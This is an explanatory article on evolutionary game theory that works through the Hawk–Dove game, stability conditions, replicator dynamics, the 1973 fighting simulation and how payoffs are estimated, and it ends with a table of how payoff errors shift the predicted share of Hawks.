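# Why evolutionary game models leave out detail: payoffs, simplification and the limits of numeric prediction

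## A simple model of animal fights and the terms it needs

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematical biology that treats social behaviour as a game. Each animal follows a rule for dealing with others, such as "always fight for food". The result of an encounter for each animal depends on its own rule and its opponent's, and rules that lead to more offspring become more common over the generations. Biologists have used the theory since the 1970s to study fighting, signalling and cooperation, and social scientists have since applied it to human behaviour. The models are often as small as four numbers in a table and an equation that uses them to calculate how fast each rule spreads. Working through an example makes it easier to judge how such a small model could explain anything about real animals, and the usual first example is about fights.

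### The puzzle of limited fighting

Animals of the same species compete for mates, territory and food, often without serious injury. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), the paper that launched the field, gives some odd examples. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx's horns are so long and point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to aim them at each other. A reviewer in the London Review of Books retold the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's account of a cichlid fish whose contests end in harmless mouth-pulling. A male that starts this stage a few seconds early finds its rival's flank unprotected, but stops its thrust before its teeth touch the skin.

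This is puzzling because winners leave more offspring than losers, so one would expect natural selection to produce the most effective weapons and a readiness to use them. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes the biologist Julian Huxley's view that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species". Lorenz thought much the same.

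The problem with that answer is that if one male fights without restraint in a species where all the others hold back, he will win his fights and father more sons than they do. His sons will fight as he did, and any harm to the species will come later and won't stop them from spreading. For restraint to last because it benefits the species, groups would have to flourish or die out according to how restrained their members were, and this effect would have to outweigh the advantage of unrestrained fighters within each group. Biologists call this process group selection. Maynard Smith and Price thought it effective only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for an explanation in which holding back benefits the individual animal.

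The idea was originally Price's. According to Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Price sent *Nature* a manuscript that was far too long for the journal. Maynard Smith read it and advised against printing it at that length. He later found that Price had never published the idea and had moved on to something else, and the two wrote the paper together.

Not all animals show restraint in fights, and a good explanation has to allow for the exceptions. *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara's (2023) review of the field's first fifty years, gives the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death over a colony that only one can inherit.

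### The Hawk–Dove game

The 1973 paper relied on a computer simulation of five fighting rules. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents a simpler game, with a short proof, that has only two rules, Hawk and Dove. Many accounts credit this game to the 1973 paper, which Leimar and McNamara point out is not strictly correct. Hawk and Dove stand for two ways of behaving within a single species.

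Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk attacks and keeps going until it is injured or its opponent runs. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. An injury lowers an animal's payoff by C. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize and an even chance of getting hurt, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize and the Dove gets nothing but is unharmed. Two Doves get V/2 each on average, whether they share the prize, as in some versions, or one of them wins it after some display, with equal chances, as in Maynard Smith and Parker.

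With V = 2 and C = 5 the table looks like this:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 = −1.5 | V = 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Which rule does better? That depends on whom an animal is likely to meet. Suppose that 40% of the population are Hawks and that animals meet at random. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, and a Dove averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. At any other mix the two averages differ:

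| Share of Hawks | Average for a Hawk | Average for a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | −0.45 | 0.3 |

When Hawks are rare, they mostly meet Doves and do very well, so they increase. As they become common, they meet one another more often, until the Doves, who run away before they are injured, do better on average. If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff exceeds a Dove's by (V − xC)/2. The population settles where this difference is zero, at x = V/C, which here is 2/5, or 40% Hawks. If the prize outweighs the injury (V > C), the difference is positive at every mix and Hawks take over completely.

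Most encounters in this population are peaceful, even though each animal's behaviour serves only itself. With 40% Hawks, two Hawks meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests, and the other 84% end without injury. The species would do better if every animal were a Dove, because each would then average 1 per contest instead of the 0.6 it averages at the stable mix. But the first Hawk to appear in an all-Dove population would earn 2 per contest, and its descendants would spread.

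### Strategy, payoff, fitness

"Hawk" and "Dove" are strategies, which are rules that specify what an individual will do in every situation that can arise in the game. Following a strategy involves no reasoning. *Game Theory in the Ecological Context* (Riechert and Hammerstein, 1983) describes plants and animals as "merely the performers of an inherited program". A pure strategy always prescribes the same act in the same situation, while a mixed strategy prescribes acts with fixed probabilities, for example "attack in 40% of contests, at random".

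The numbers in the table are payoffs, which combine all of an encounter's effects on a player's reproduction. Maynard Smith and Parker define a payoff as the change in an animal's expected number of offspring from using the strategy. Fitness is an individual's total expected reproductive success. In the basic models, it equals a constant, the same for every animal, plus the average payoff from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, stress the importance of this shared constant, which means that animals differ in fitness only because of the game.

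Maynard Smith thought fitness gave biologists an advantage over economists. Applying game theory to people requires putting money, injury and death on one scale of preference, and it is not obvious how to do that. For animals, natural selection provides the scale, at least in principle, because a wound and a meal both change how many offspring an animal has.

Hawk–Dove also shows frequency dependence, which means that a strategy's success depends on how common each strategy is in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces this idea, which is older than the game, to the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. He used it in 1930 to explain why many species produce about as many males as females even when most males never mate. If females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce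 sons have more grandchildren, and the surplus of females shrinks.

### When a strategy is stable

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. To make this exact, write E(A, B) for the payoff to an animal that plays A against one that plays B. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J in the game, one of two conditions holds:

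1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost nobody but residents, so its success at first depends on how well it does against them. If it does worse against residents than they do against each other, it dies out. If it does equally well, its numbers may drift upwards by chance until mutants start to meet each other. The second condition then applies, and the residents resist invasion only if they do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

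Neither pure strategy passes in the example, since a mutant Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the residents get −1.5, and a mutant Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the residents get 1. The mixed strategy "play Hawk with probability 0.4" does pass, but only by the second condition. Hawk, Dove and any mixture of them all average 0.6 against it, so the first comparison is a tie. If a mutant plays Hawk with some other probability q, the resident does better against this mutant than the mutant does against its own kind, by (C/2)(0.4 − q)², which is positive whenever q differs from 0.4. The proof covers only mixtures of Hawk and Dove, so adding a third rule, such as "attack only if attacked", would require a new calculation.

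A population can play Hawk 40% of the time either because four animals in ten are lifelong Hawks or because every animal mixes, playing Hawk in 40% of its fights. The standard equations do not distinguish between the two, and whether the difference matters was still unsettled in 2026. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) modelled pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers together in a finite population, where chance plays a part. They set C at twice V, which makes the stable share of Hawks one half. They found that the probability of mixers taking over stays below one however large the population is, contrary to an older argument that mixers would almost certainly take over in a large enough population. When the three types start in equal numbers, their formula gives a probability of about one half.

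### How strategies spread

The ESS test tells a modeller whether a population will stay where it is, but not how it got there. For that the field uses the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived from plain population growth. Let the users of each strategy multiply at their own rate per head. The whole population then grows at the average of those rates, weighted by how common each strategy is. A strategy that grows faster than the average takes up a larger share of the total, and the share changes at the rate

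(share of the strategy) × (its growth rate − the average growth rate).

The last step is to replace the growth rate with fitness. For Hawk–Dove, this gives x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2, where x is again the share of Hawks. The expression is positive at 10% Hawks and negative at 70%, and any population that starts with both strategies moves to a Hawk share of V/C. Tarnita and Traulsen note that the replicator equation is still the most widely used equation in the field after half a century.

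Other payoff tables lead to other kinds of outcome. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, whichever strategy starts out common enough wins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one strategy wins whatever the starting mix. The game is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. In Riechert and Hammerstein's version, each serves one year if both keep quiet and nine if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so both confess and serve nine years instead of one.

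In the general form the two strategies are Cooperate (here, keep quiet) and Defect (confess), and four letters stand for the payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a defector who meets a cooperator, and R, the reward, to each of two cooperators. P is the punishment for each of two defectors, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a cooperator who meets a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

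T > R > P > S.

Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators then falls towards zero, even though a population of cooperators would be better off than the population of defectors that replaces it. Hawk–Dove becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when V exceeds C. With V = 6 and C = 5, a Hawk gets 6 against a Dove, a Dove gets 3 against another Dove, a Hawk gets 0.5 against another Hawk, and a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk. These payoffs are in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Dove as the cooperator.

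### Payoffs without births

The same model can describe imitation as well as reproduction. Taylor and Jonker already allowed for strategies to spread either because offspring take after their parents or because individuals switch to whatever is doing well. Models of cultural evolution use the second mechanism, so higher payoffs lead to more imitation rather than more births. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) is a recent example that uses the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to stop and claim the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Agents copy those whose strategy earned more, and when the population is infinitely large this copying follows the replicator equation.

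*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) applies Hawk–Dove to drivers at a lane merge, some of whom claim the right of way while others negotiate it. But it warns that "cultural fitness" is not well defined. A habit can spread in one setting but not another, and it can spread without anyone having more children. The payoff can instead be read as a reward in learning. People repeat behaviour that has been rewarded, and when many such learners interact, their behaviour as a group approximately follows the replicator equation. The same mathematics then applies, but it is less clear what one unit of V would be.

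### What the table leaves out

Maynard Smith and Price admitted that their models left out many complications, and Hawk–Dove is even simpler. It omits most of what a field biologist would record about a fight, which raises the question of why anyone should trust its results.

The model doesn't specify a species, so the same four payoffs apply to snakes, deer and fish. Fangs and antlers affect only the size of C, and any two Hawks have equal chances, so no animal is bigger or better armed than another. The model has no genes, and offspring inherit a parent's whole strategy. Animals don't age or remember previous opponents, and Maynard Smith thought these two omissions were perhaps the most important in his own models. *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* has to split the single growth rate into births and deaths before it can include age. The model also has no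 locations, so an animal is equally likely to meet any other member of the population, however far apart they live. It uses only the share of Hawks, not the number of animals, so 20 Hawks among 50 animals are equivalent to 20 million among 50 million. *Density games* describes the standard approach as assuming an infinitely large population, with a variable death rate that keeps its total constant.

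## How physical outcomes are turned into payoff numbers

In the Hawk–Dove game, V and C are numbers of offspring, but a biologist in the field sees physical outcomes, such as a stag with a gash in its shoulder or a beetle that has spent the afternoon wrestling. To fill in the payoff table, a modeller has to estimate how such an outcome changes the animal's chances of surviving and breeding, express the change as a number of offspring, and average over the ways the encounter could have gone.

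### From a wound to an entry in the table

Suppose two stags compete for a group of females. The winner sires six calves that autumn, and a loser that leaves unhurt sires four elsewhere. V is then 2, because it counts only the extra calves gained by winning.

A stag that loses an all-out fight comes away wounded. Suppose one in four of these wounds is fatal, and a healthy stag of this age can expect to sire 20 more calves. The average loss is then 0.25 × 20 = 5 calves, so C is 5, although three in four wounded stags recover and lose nothing, while the rest die and lose all 20.

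The last step is to average over the possible results of the fight. Two Hawks have equal chances of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5, which is the Hawk-against-Hawk entry in the table for V = 2 and C = 5. The other three pairings involve no wounds.

The steps require different kinds of knowledge. How often a wound kills depends on factors such as infection and the weather, the number of calves a stag can still expect to father depends on his age, and his chance of winning depends on his opponent. Maynard Smith and Price were not modelling any one species in 1973, and they chose the numbers themselves. Some later field studies measured quantities like these.

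### The scores of the 1973 simulation

Price had trouble with computer simulations of fights before he and Maynard Smith published together. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, his main difficulty was finding strategies that could withstand small perturbations, and Maynard Smith solved the computing problems. They proposed a strategy they called Retaliator as one that is restrained and benefits the individual.

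In the simulation two animals take turns. At each turn an animal can use a "conventional" tactic that is unlikely to hurt anyone, use a dangerous tactic, or retreat and lose. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. Maynard Smith and Price then scored the result like this:

| Result for an animal | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning | +60 |
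| Retreating unhurt | 0 |
| Serious injury | −100 |
| Each scratch (a dangerous move by the opponent that does no serious injury) | −2 |
| Time and energy saved, unless seriously injured | from 0 for the longest contests to +20 for very short ones |

The animals were equally strong and followed one of five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as the opponent does.
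- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless the opponent attacks, and then hits back.
- Prober-Retaliator is like Retaliator, but 5% of the time it tries a dangerous move, and it continues if the opponent doesn't respond in kind.

The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. These are the average scores, with each row showing what a strategy gets against the five opponents:

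| | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Some of these entries can be reconstructed by hand. With a 10% risk of serious injury per blow, a fight between two Hawks lasts ten blows on average, nine causing scratches and the last a serious injury. Together, the two animals gain 60 for the win and lose 100 for the injury and 18 for the scratches, a total of −58. The table gives −19.5 each, or −39 for the pair, so the winner's bonus for saved time must have averaged about 19.

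Reading down a strategy's column shows whether it is stable. In a population of Hawks, a Mouse gets 19.5 and a Bully 4.9, both better than the Hawks' own −19.5, so Hawk is not an ESS. In the Retaliator column, no payoff is higher than the Retaliators' own 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an ESS, "though Mouse does equally well". They expected a population to end up mainly as Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators. Prober-Retaliators would take over if more than 7% of the animals were Mice, since probing is an advantage only against Mice, and they noted that a real population always contains some young, old or sick animals that behave like Mice.

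Leimar and McNamara think that Cold War theories of deterrence inspired the Retaliator strategy. Price knew that literature well and had a contract to write a book about the Cold War, but he never finished the book.

Gale and Eaves questioned the conclusion in 1975. Leimar and McNamara describe this as an objection to its numerical correctness. The table shows one problem. Mouse ties with Retaliator, so under the second ESS condition, which the 1973 paper also states, Retaliators must do better against Mice than Mice do against each other. Both get 29.0, so Retaliator fails the test. They tie because neither animal ever starts a dangerous fight, so in a population of only Mice and Retaliators, all of them behave the same way. Mice can therefore become common by chance, and a Hawk or a Bully, which gets 80 from each Mouse, can then invade.

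Later mathematicians came to much the same view. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, analysed a simplified version of the five-strategy game and found that chance fluctuations could let Mice into a population of Retaliators. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found a similar weakness in a four-strategy version. Slight changes to the game could make Retaliator properly stable, but they also created a second stable population, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies.

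The 1973 table already allows a mixture of this kind. If about 58% of the animals are Hawks and 42% are Bullies, both types average 20.4 points. A rare Mouse would average 19.5 in this population, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. A population that starts near this mixture will stay there, and dangerous fighting will be common. The Mouse's average is less than one point too low, and a win is worth 60, so a small change in the scores might let Mice invade.

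Retaliator does no better in a smaller game with only Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* reports that the stable outcome of this game is a mixture of Hawks and Doves, though mistakes by the animals might change the result. A Retaliator does as well as a Dove against peaceful opponents, but it gets hurt fighting Hawks.

The finding that all-out fighting is not stable held up better, although it also depends on the scores. Maynard Smith and Price noted that the finding would fail if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, since striking first would then be an advantage. It would also fail if retreating unhurt scored −100, the same as an injury, as it might in a species where a male fights only once in his life and has nothing to save himself for. A score of −500 for an injury would suit a long-lived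 species with many chances to mate, and would favour still more caution. The gap between 0 for retreating and −100 for an injury therefore represents the animal's prospects for the rest of its life. Leimar and McNamara conclude that such prospects explain dangerous fighting better than threats of retaliation do.

Schuster and colleagues call the choice of numerical scores "somewhat arbitrary" because no experiment can measure them directly. The order of the scores is easier to defend, since few people would dispute that a serious injury is worse than some wasted time.

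### One number for unlike events

An insect that competes for a mate but can't seriously hurt its rival can have the same V and C as the stag. If it loses an all-out struggle, it is unharmed but exhausted, and it always loses time in which it would have produced five offspring. Winning is worth two offspring, so V is 2 and C is 5.

The two tables are therefore identical. The Hawk–Dove model predicts 40% Hawks in both species, even though an animal in one runs a 25% risk of death and an animal in the other is certain to lose some time.

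Modellers can accept this because natural selection depends on differences in reproduction. If two strategies leave equal numbers of offspring, they spread equally well, even if one is painful and the other is slow. The shared scale, which Maynard Smith saw as biology's advantage over economics, also lets a modeller add up different kinds of loss. If the stag that lost the fight also lost a week's grazing, worth a tenth of a calf, C would rise from 5 to 5.1. Without a shared scale, a modeller could hardly say whether an animal should risk a wound to save an hour, or whether stags or insects have more to lose from a fight.

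Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, called quantities like this "sufficient parameters". He imagined that a model of a natural population that left nothing out might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists instead use a few higher-level quantities that together keep most of the important information about the level being studied. One of his examples was fitness, which brings all the physiological interactions of an animal's genes into the models of population genetics. He borrowed the term from statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a summary of some data, such as an average, that keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest.

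Many different sets of details can produce the same summary, which Levins saw as both a strength of such summaries and a source of imprecision. His example was the "uncertainty" of an environment, which can come from changes over time, patchiness or a shortage of food. A theory can predict how uncertainty affects a species, but someone who observes those effects cannot infer which of the three caused them.

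Payoffs have the same limitation. A biologist who finds that 40% of the animals in a population are Hawks might infer that V/C is 0.4. But the prize and the cost could be 2 and 5 or 20 and 50, and the cost could come from wounds or from lost time. The source of the cost matters when conditions change. If milder winters halve the stag's risk of dying from a wound, its C falls from 5 to 2.5 and the predicted share of Hawks rises to 80%. The insect's cost comes from lost time, so its share of Hawks stays at 40%. The original payoff table is the same for both animals. Levins proposed supplementing the general theory with subordinate models that connect the summary to its causes, which here would mean one model of how stags die and another of how insects spend their time.

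### What an average hides

The stag's loss also depends more on luck. An insect that loses a fight always forgoes five offspring, while a stag that loses forgoes either 20 or none. The table records only the average, and this simplification is often harmless in a large population. Out of 100 stags that lose a fight, about 25 die, so there are about 500 fewer calves, the same total loss as for 100 losing insects.

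The argument relies on each stag's luck being independent of the others'. According to Levins, when individuals of one generation meet different conditions in different places, their results add up and the growth of their type is the ordinary average, but when conditions change from one generation to the next, the growth rates multiply.

For example, a steady strategy might double its number of users every generation, while a risky one multiplies its number by 3.5 in good conditions and by 1 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, so the risky strategy multiplies its users by 2.25 on average. If half its users do well and half do badly in every generation, their number grows by a factor of 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, in ten generations, compared with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the steady strategy. But if good and bad conditions alternate and affect everyone at once, the risky strategy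 grows by a factor of only 3.5⁵, or about 525, so it does worse than the steady one despite its higher average.

The stags' wounds might kill only in hard winters, which come one year in four. Averaged over many years, a wound still carries a 25% risk of death, and the calculation above still gives C = 5. In a hard winter, however, all the wounded stags die, and the strategy that led them to fight may lose more than it can regain in good years. A payoff matrix built from the average cost would then overstate the payoff of fighting.

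Small populations are a problem even when each animal's luck is independent, because there are too few animals for good and bad luck to cancel out. If only four stags are wounded in a season and each has a one-in-four chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, but two or more die about a quarter of the time.

### From payoff to fitness

In the replicator equation, differences in average payoff directly set how fast each strategy spreads or declines. Models of small populations usually pick one individual at a time to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Because a payoff can be negative and a probability can't, the modeller needs a second conversion in these models, from payoff to fitness.

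Two formulas are common. The linear one is

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff,

and the exponential one is

fitness = e^(w × payoff).

The number w, written β in many papers, is the intensity of selection, which sets how much the game affects an animal's fitness compared with everything else in its life. When w is 0, every animal has a fitness of 1 and which strategy spreads depends only on chance. In the linear form, when w is 1, fitness depends only on the game.

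With 10% Hawks in the example above, a Hawk averages 1.65 and a Dove 0.9. The Hawk's advantage in fitness then depends on both w and the formula:

| Intensity w | Hawk's fitness ÷ Dove's, linear | Hawk's fitness ÷ Dove's, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Where payoffs can be negative, the linear formula only works up to a certain intensity. At 70% Hawks, a Hawk averages −0.45, and with w = 1 this would also be its fitness, which can't be negative. The linear formula also depends on where the payoff scale starts. With w = 1, adding 10 to every payoff cuts the Hawk's advantage from 1.83 to 1.07. Schuster and colleagues show that adding the same number to every payoff leaves the paths of the replicator equation unchanged. It also leaves the exponential ratios unchanged, since they depend only on the difference between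 the two payoffs.

Biology does not determine which formula should be used to convert payoff into fitness, as Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012) point out in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*. They require only that a higher payoff lead to a higher fitness.

The choice of conversion formula matters little when w is small. Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, compared a broad class of formulas and found that under weak selection they differ only by a constant factor, which a modeller can absorb by rescaling w. A factor above one strengthens selection, a factor between zero and one weakens it, and a negative factor would reverse its direction. However, a formula with a negative factor gives animals with higher payoffs a lower fitness, which Altrock and colleagues rule out by definition.

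Increasing the intensity of selection, w, can slow the spread of a favoured strategy. Altrock and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 20, starting with one defector among cooperators, and calculated how long defection takes to spread to everyone when it succeeds. This takes 380 steps on average without selection and about 71 under very strong selection. With their payoffs, the time first rises by up to about 4% as w increases from zero, and it stays above 380 steps until w reaches roughly 0.07. Defection spreads quickly at first, but the last few cooperators can take a long time to disappear. The effect is smaller in larger populations.

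The result can also depend on whether the modeller averages payoffs before or after converting them to fitness. Altrock and colleagues assume that animals interact far more often than they breed, so each animal's luck evens out and the formula applies to its average payoff. Suppose instead that each animal has only one contest before it breeds. At the stable mix of 40% Hawks, four in five Hawks win the prize, worth 2, and the fifth is injured and gets −5. Three in ten Doves get 2 and the rest get nothing. Both strategies average 0.6, so converting the averages makes them equally fit. But if the modeller applies the exponential formula with w = 0.1 to each animal's own payoff and then takes the average, Hawks have a fitness of 1.098 and Doves 1.066, so Hawks keep increasing past 40%. This happens because the exponential curve bends upwards, which raises the average fitness of a strategy with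 widely spread payoffs. The linear formula gives the two strategies equal fitness in either order.

### Payoffs and utilities

Economists used payoff tables long before biologists did. The entries are utilities, which express how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. In the standard theory, economists derive utilities from a person's choices between gambles, so the numbers already include the person's attitude to risk. For example, if getting nothing has a utility of zero, someone who prefers a certain £50 to an even chance of £100 has a utility for £50 that is more than half their utility for £100. Because utilities are derived this way, economists can safely average them over possible outcomes. Biologists can safely average offspring numbers only when selection responds to that average, and the example of good and bad years shows that it sometimes doesn't.

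Potochnik's *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games* describes how biologists usually explain the switch from social to evolutionary games. Organisms replace rational agents, inherited traits replace chosen actions, and lifetime fitness replaces utility. Natural selection replaces deliberation, and it changes the make-up of a population rather than anyone's mind.

She thinks the break is less clean than this suggests. In theory a payoff is a contribution to lifetime fitness, but she suspects that in many models it is closer to the immediate result of one encounter. That is acceptable when the immediate result is a good proxy for lifetime fitness, but it can go wrong when the behaviour has regular later effects. Even counting all offspring may not be enough, since Fisher's account of the sex ratio works only if one counts grandchildren.

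Her main example comes from the biologist Joan Roughgarden. Two birds share a nest, and each can guard it or look for food. If one guards and the other forages, the guard gets a payoff of 4 and the forager, which is more exposed to predators, gets 2. If both guard, some of the chicks starve and each parent gets 1. If both forage, a predator takes the brood and each gets 0. These numbers may describe the nest correctly and still misstate lifetime fitness. If a bird always guards, its partner might refuse to forage, or it might have more trouble finding a mate the next year. If such consequences lowered the guard's payoff by 3, it would really get 1, which is less than the forager's 2.

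Potochnik finds a similar gap in models of reciprocal altruism, in which animals help those that help them in return. Biologists usually describe these situations as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the label fits only a single round. Suppose that T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that two animals meet ten times. An animal playing Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two Tit for Tat players score 30 each. A constant defector scores 14 against Tit for Tat, which it can exploit only once, and Tit for Tat scores 9. Two defectors score 10 each. Over the ten rounds, the best reply to Tit for Tat is Tit for Tat and the best reply to defection is defection. The repeated game is therefore a coordination game, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma defection is always the best reply. A true Prisoner's Dilemma in lifetime fitness is also possible, but Potochnik notes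 that most work on the evolution of cooperation does not cover it.

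## Why the models predict kinds and directions of outcome, not exact numbers

Payoffs are hard to measure, and two biologists studying the same stags could easily arrive at different values of V and C. How much this matters depends on what they want to predict. They may want to predict the kind of outcome, meaning whether one strategy wins, both coexist, or the winner depends on the starting mix. They may want to predict the direction in which the outcome moves when a condition changes, such as whether deadlier wounds would mean fewer Hawks. Or they may want to predict a number, such as 40% Hawks. Errors in the payoffs usually affect the kind of outcome least and the number most, and for games with two strategies a few lines of algebra show why.

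### Four kinds of outcome from two signs

Number the strategies 1 and 2, and write a₁₂ for what a user of strategy 1 gets against a user of strategy 2, a₂₁ for what strategy 2 gets against strategy 1, and so on. If a share x of the population uses strategy 1, its users average a₁₁x + a₁₂(1 − x), and the users of strategy 2 average a₂₁x + a₂₂(1 − x). Subtracting gives

advantage of strategy 1 = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(1 − x) − (a₂₁ − a₁₁)x.

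Under the replicator equation, strategy 1 spreads when its average payoff is higher than strategy 2's and declines when it is lower. *Evolutionary games* (2018) points out that the four payoffs enter the equation only through two differences. The difference a₁₂ − a₂₂ is the advantage of a rare user of strategy 1 in a population that uses strategy 2, and a₂₁ − a₁₁ is the advantage of a rare user of strategy 2 in a population that uses strategy 1. If the difference is positive, the rare strategy can invade.

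The advantage of strategy 1 is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once, and its signs at the two ends settle the outcome:

| a₁₂ − a₂₂ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Both strategies coexist | Hawk–Dove with V below C |
| positive | negative | Strategy 1 takes over | Hawk–Dove with V above C, Hawk as strategy 1 |
| negative | positive | Strategy 2 takes over | Prisoner's Dilemma, Cooperate as strategy 1 |
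| negative | negative | Whichever starts out common enough wins | Choosing a side of the road |

In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 5, a rare Hawk among Doves gets 2 − 1 = 1 more than the Doves do, and a rare Dove among Hawks gets 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 more than the Hawks do. Each strategy can invade the other, so they coexist.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008) give the same classification in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* and add the neutral case, in which both differences are zero and selection favours neither strategy. The names of the four kinds vary between authors, so it is safer to identify them by the signs of the differences. For example, Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2016) label the bottom row of the table "anti-coordination" in *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods*, but other authors usually reserve that name for games like Hawk–Dove.

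### Changes to the payoffs that make no difference

If a biologist counts tenths of a calf instead of calves, every payoff becomes ten times larger. Both payoff differences also grow tenfold but keep their signs, so the kind of outcome is the same, although the population reaches it faster in the model. Multiplying the payoffs by any other positive number also leaves the kind of outcome unchanged.

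Adding a constant to every payoff against a given opponent doesn't change the prediction either. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists this among the basic facts about the replicator equation. Suppose Hawks are noisy and attract predators, so any animal that meets one loses 3, whether it fights or runs away. Against a Hawk, another Hawk now gets −4.5 and a Dove gets −3, so the Dove is still better off by 1.5. The loss cancels out because it doesn't depend on what the animal does.

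A modeller can use this rule to simplify the table. Adding 1.5 to both payoffs against a Hawk and subtracting 1 from both payoffs against a Dove gives

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | 0 | 1 |
| A Dove gets | 1.5 | 0 |

and the population behaves exactly as before. The biologist therefore doesn't need to know what two Doves get from sharing, only how much more a Hawk would have got in the same position. Adami and colleagues caution that the rule holds for infinite, well-mixed populations and can fail where animals interact only with their neighbours. It also assumes that the two strategies would grow equally fast without the game.

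The rule applies only to which strategies spread, not to how well the animals do. With the noisy Hawks, the stable share of Hawks is still 40%, but the average payoff falls from 0.6 to −0.6, which could matter a great deal to the species. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, adding 10 to both payoffs against a defector doesn't stop defectors from taking over. But a population of defectors now averages 11 and a population of cooperators 3, so the game is no longer a dilemma. A modeller needs to know more than the two signs to claim that selection makes everyone worse off.

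With two strategies, changing how they spread also leaves the kind of outcome the same. Traulsen and Hauert describe an extreme form of imitation in which individuals copy anyone who is doing better, however small the margin. This changes how fast a large population moves but not the direction, since the more successful strategy still gains. In a finite population, coexistence is temporary because chance will eventually eliminate one of the strategies. But the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size, so even a moderately large population can stay mixed for a very long time.

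### Why the number is more fragile

Where the two strategies coexist, the population settles at the mix that makes the advantage of strategy 1 zero. Solving for x gives

x = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)/(a₁₂ − a₂₂ + a₂₁ − a₁₁).

In the Hawk–Dove example, the equilibrium share of Hawks is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and in general it reduces to V/C. The harmless changes described above don't affect this share either, but any error that alters the ratio of the two payoff differences will change it.

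Suppose the biologist's estimates of V = 2 and C = 5 could each be wrong by 20% in either direction. The predicted share of Hawks is then:

| | C = 4 | C = 5 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1.6 | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| V = 2 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| V = 2.4 | 60% | 48% | 40% |

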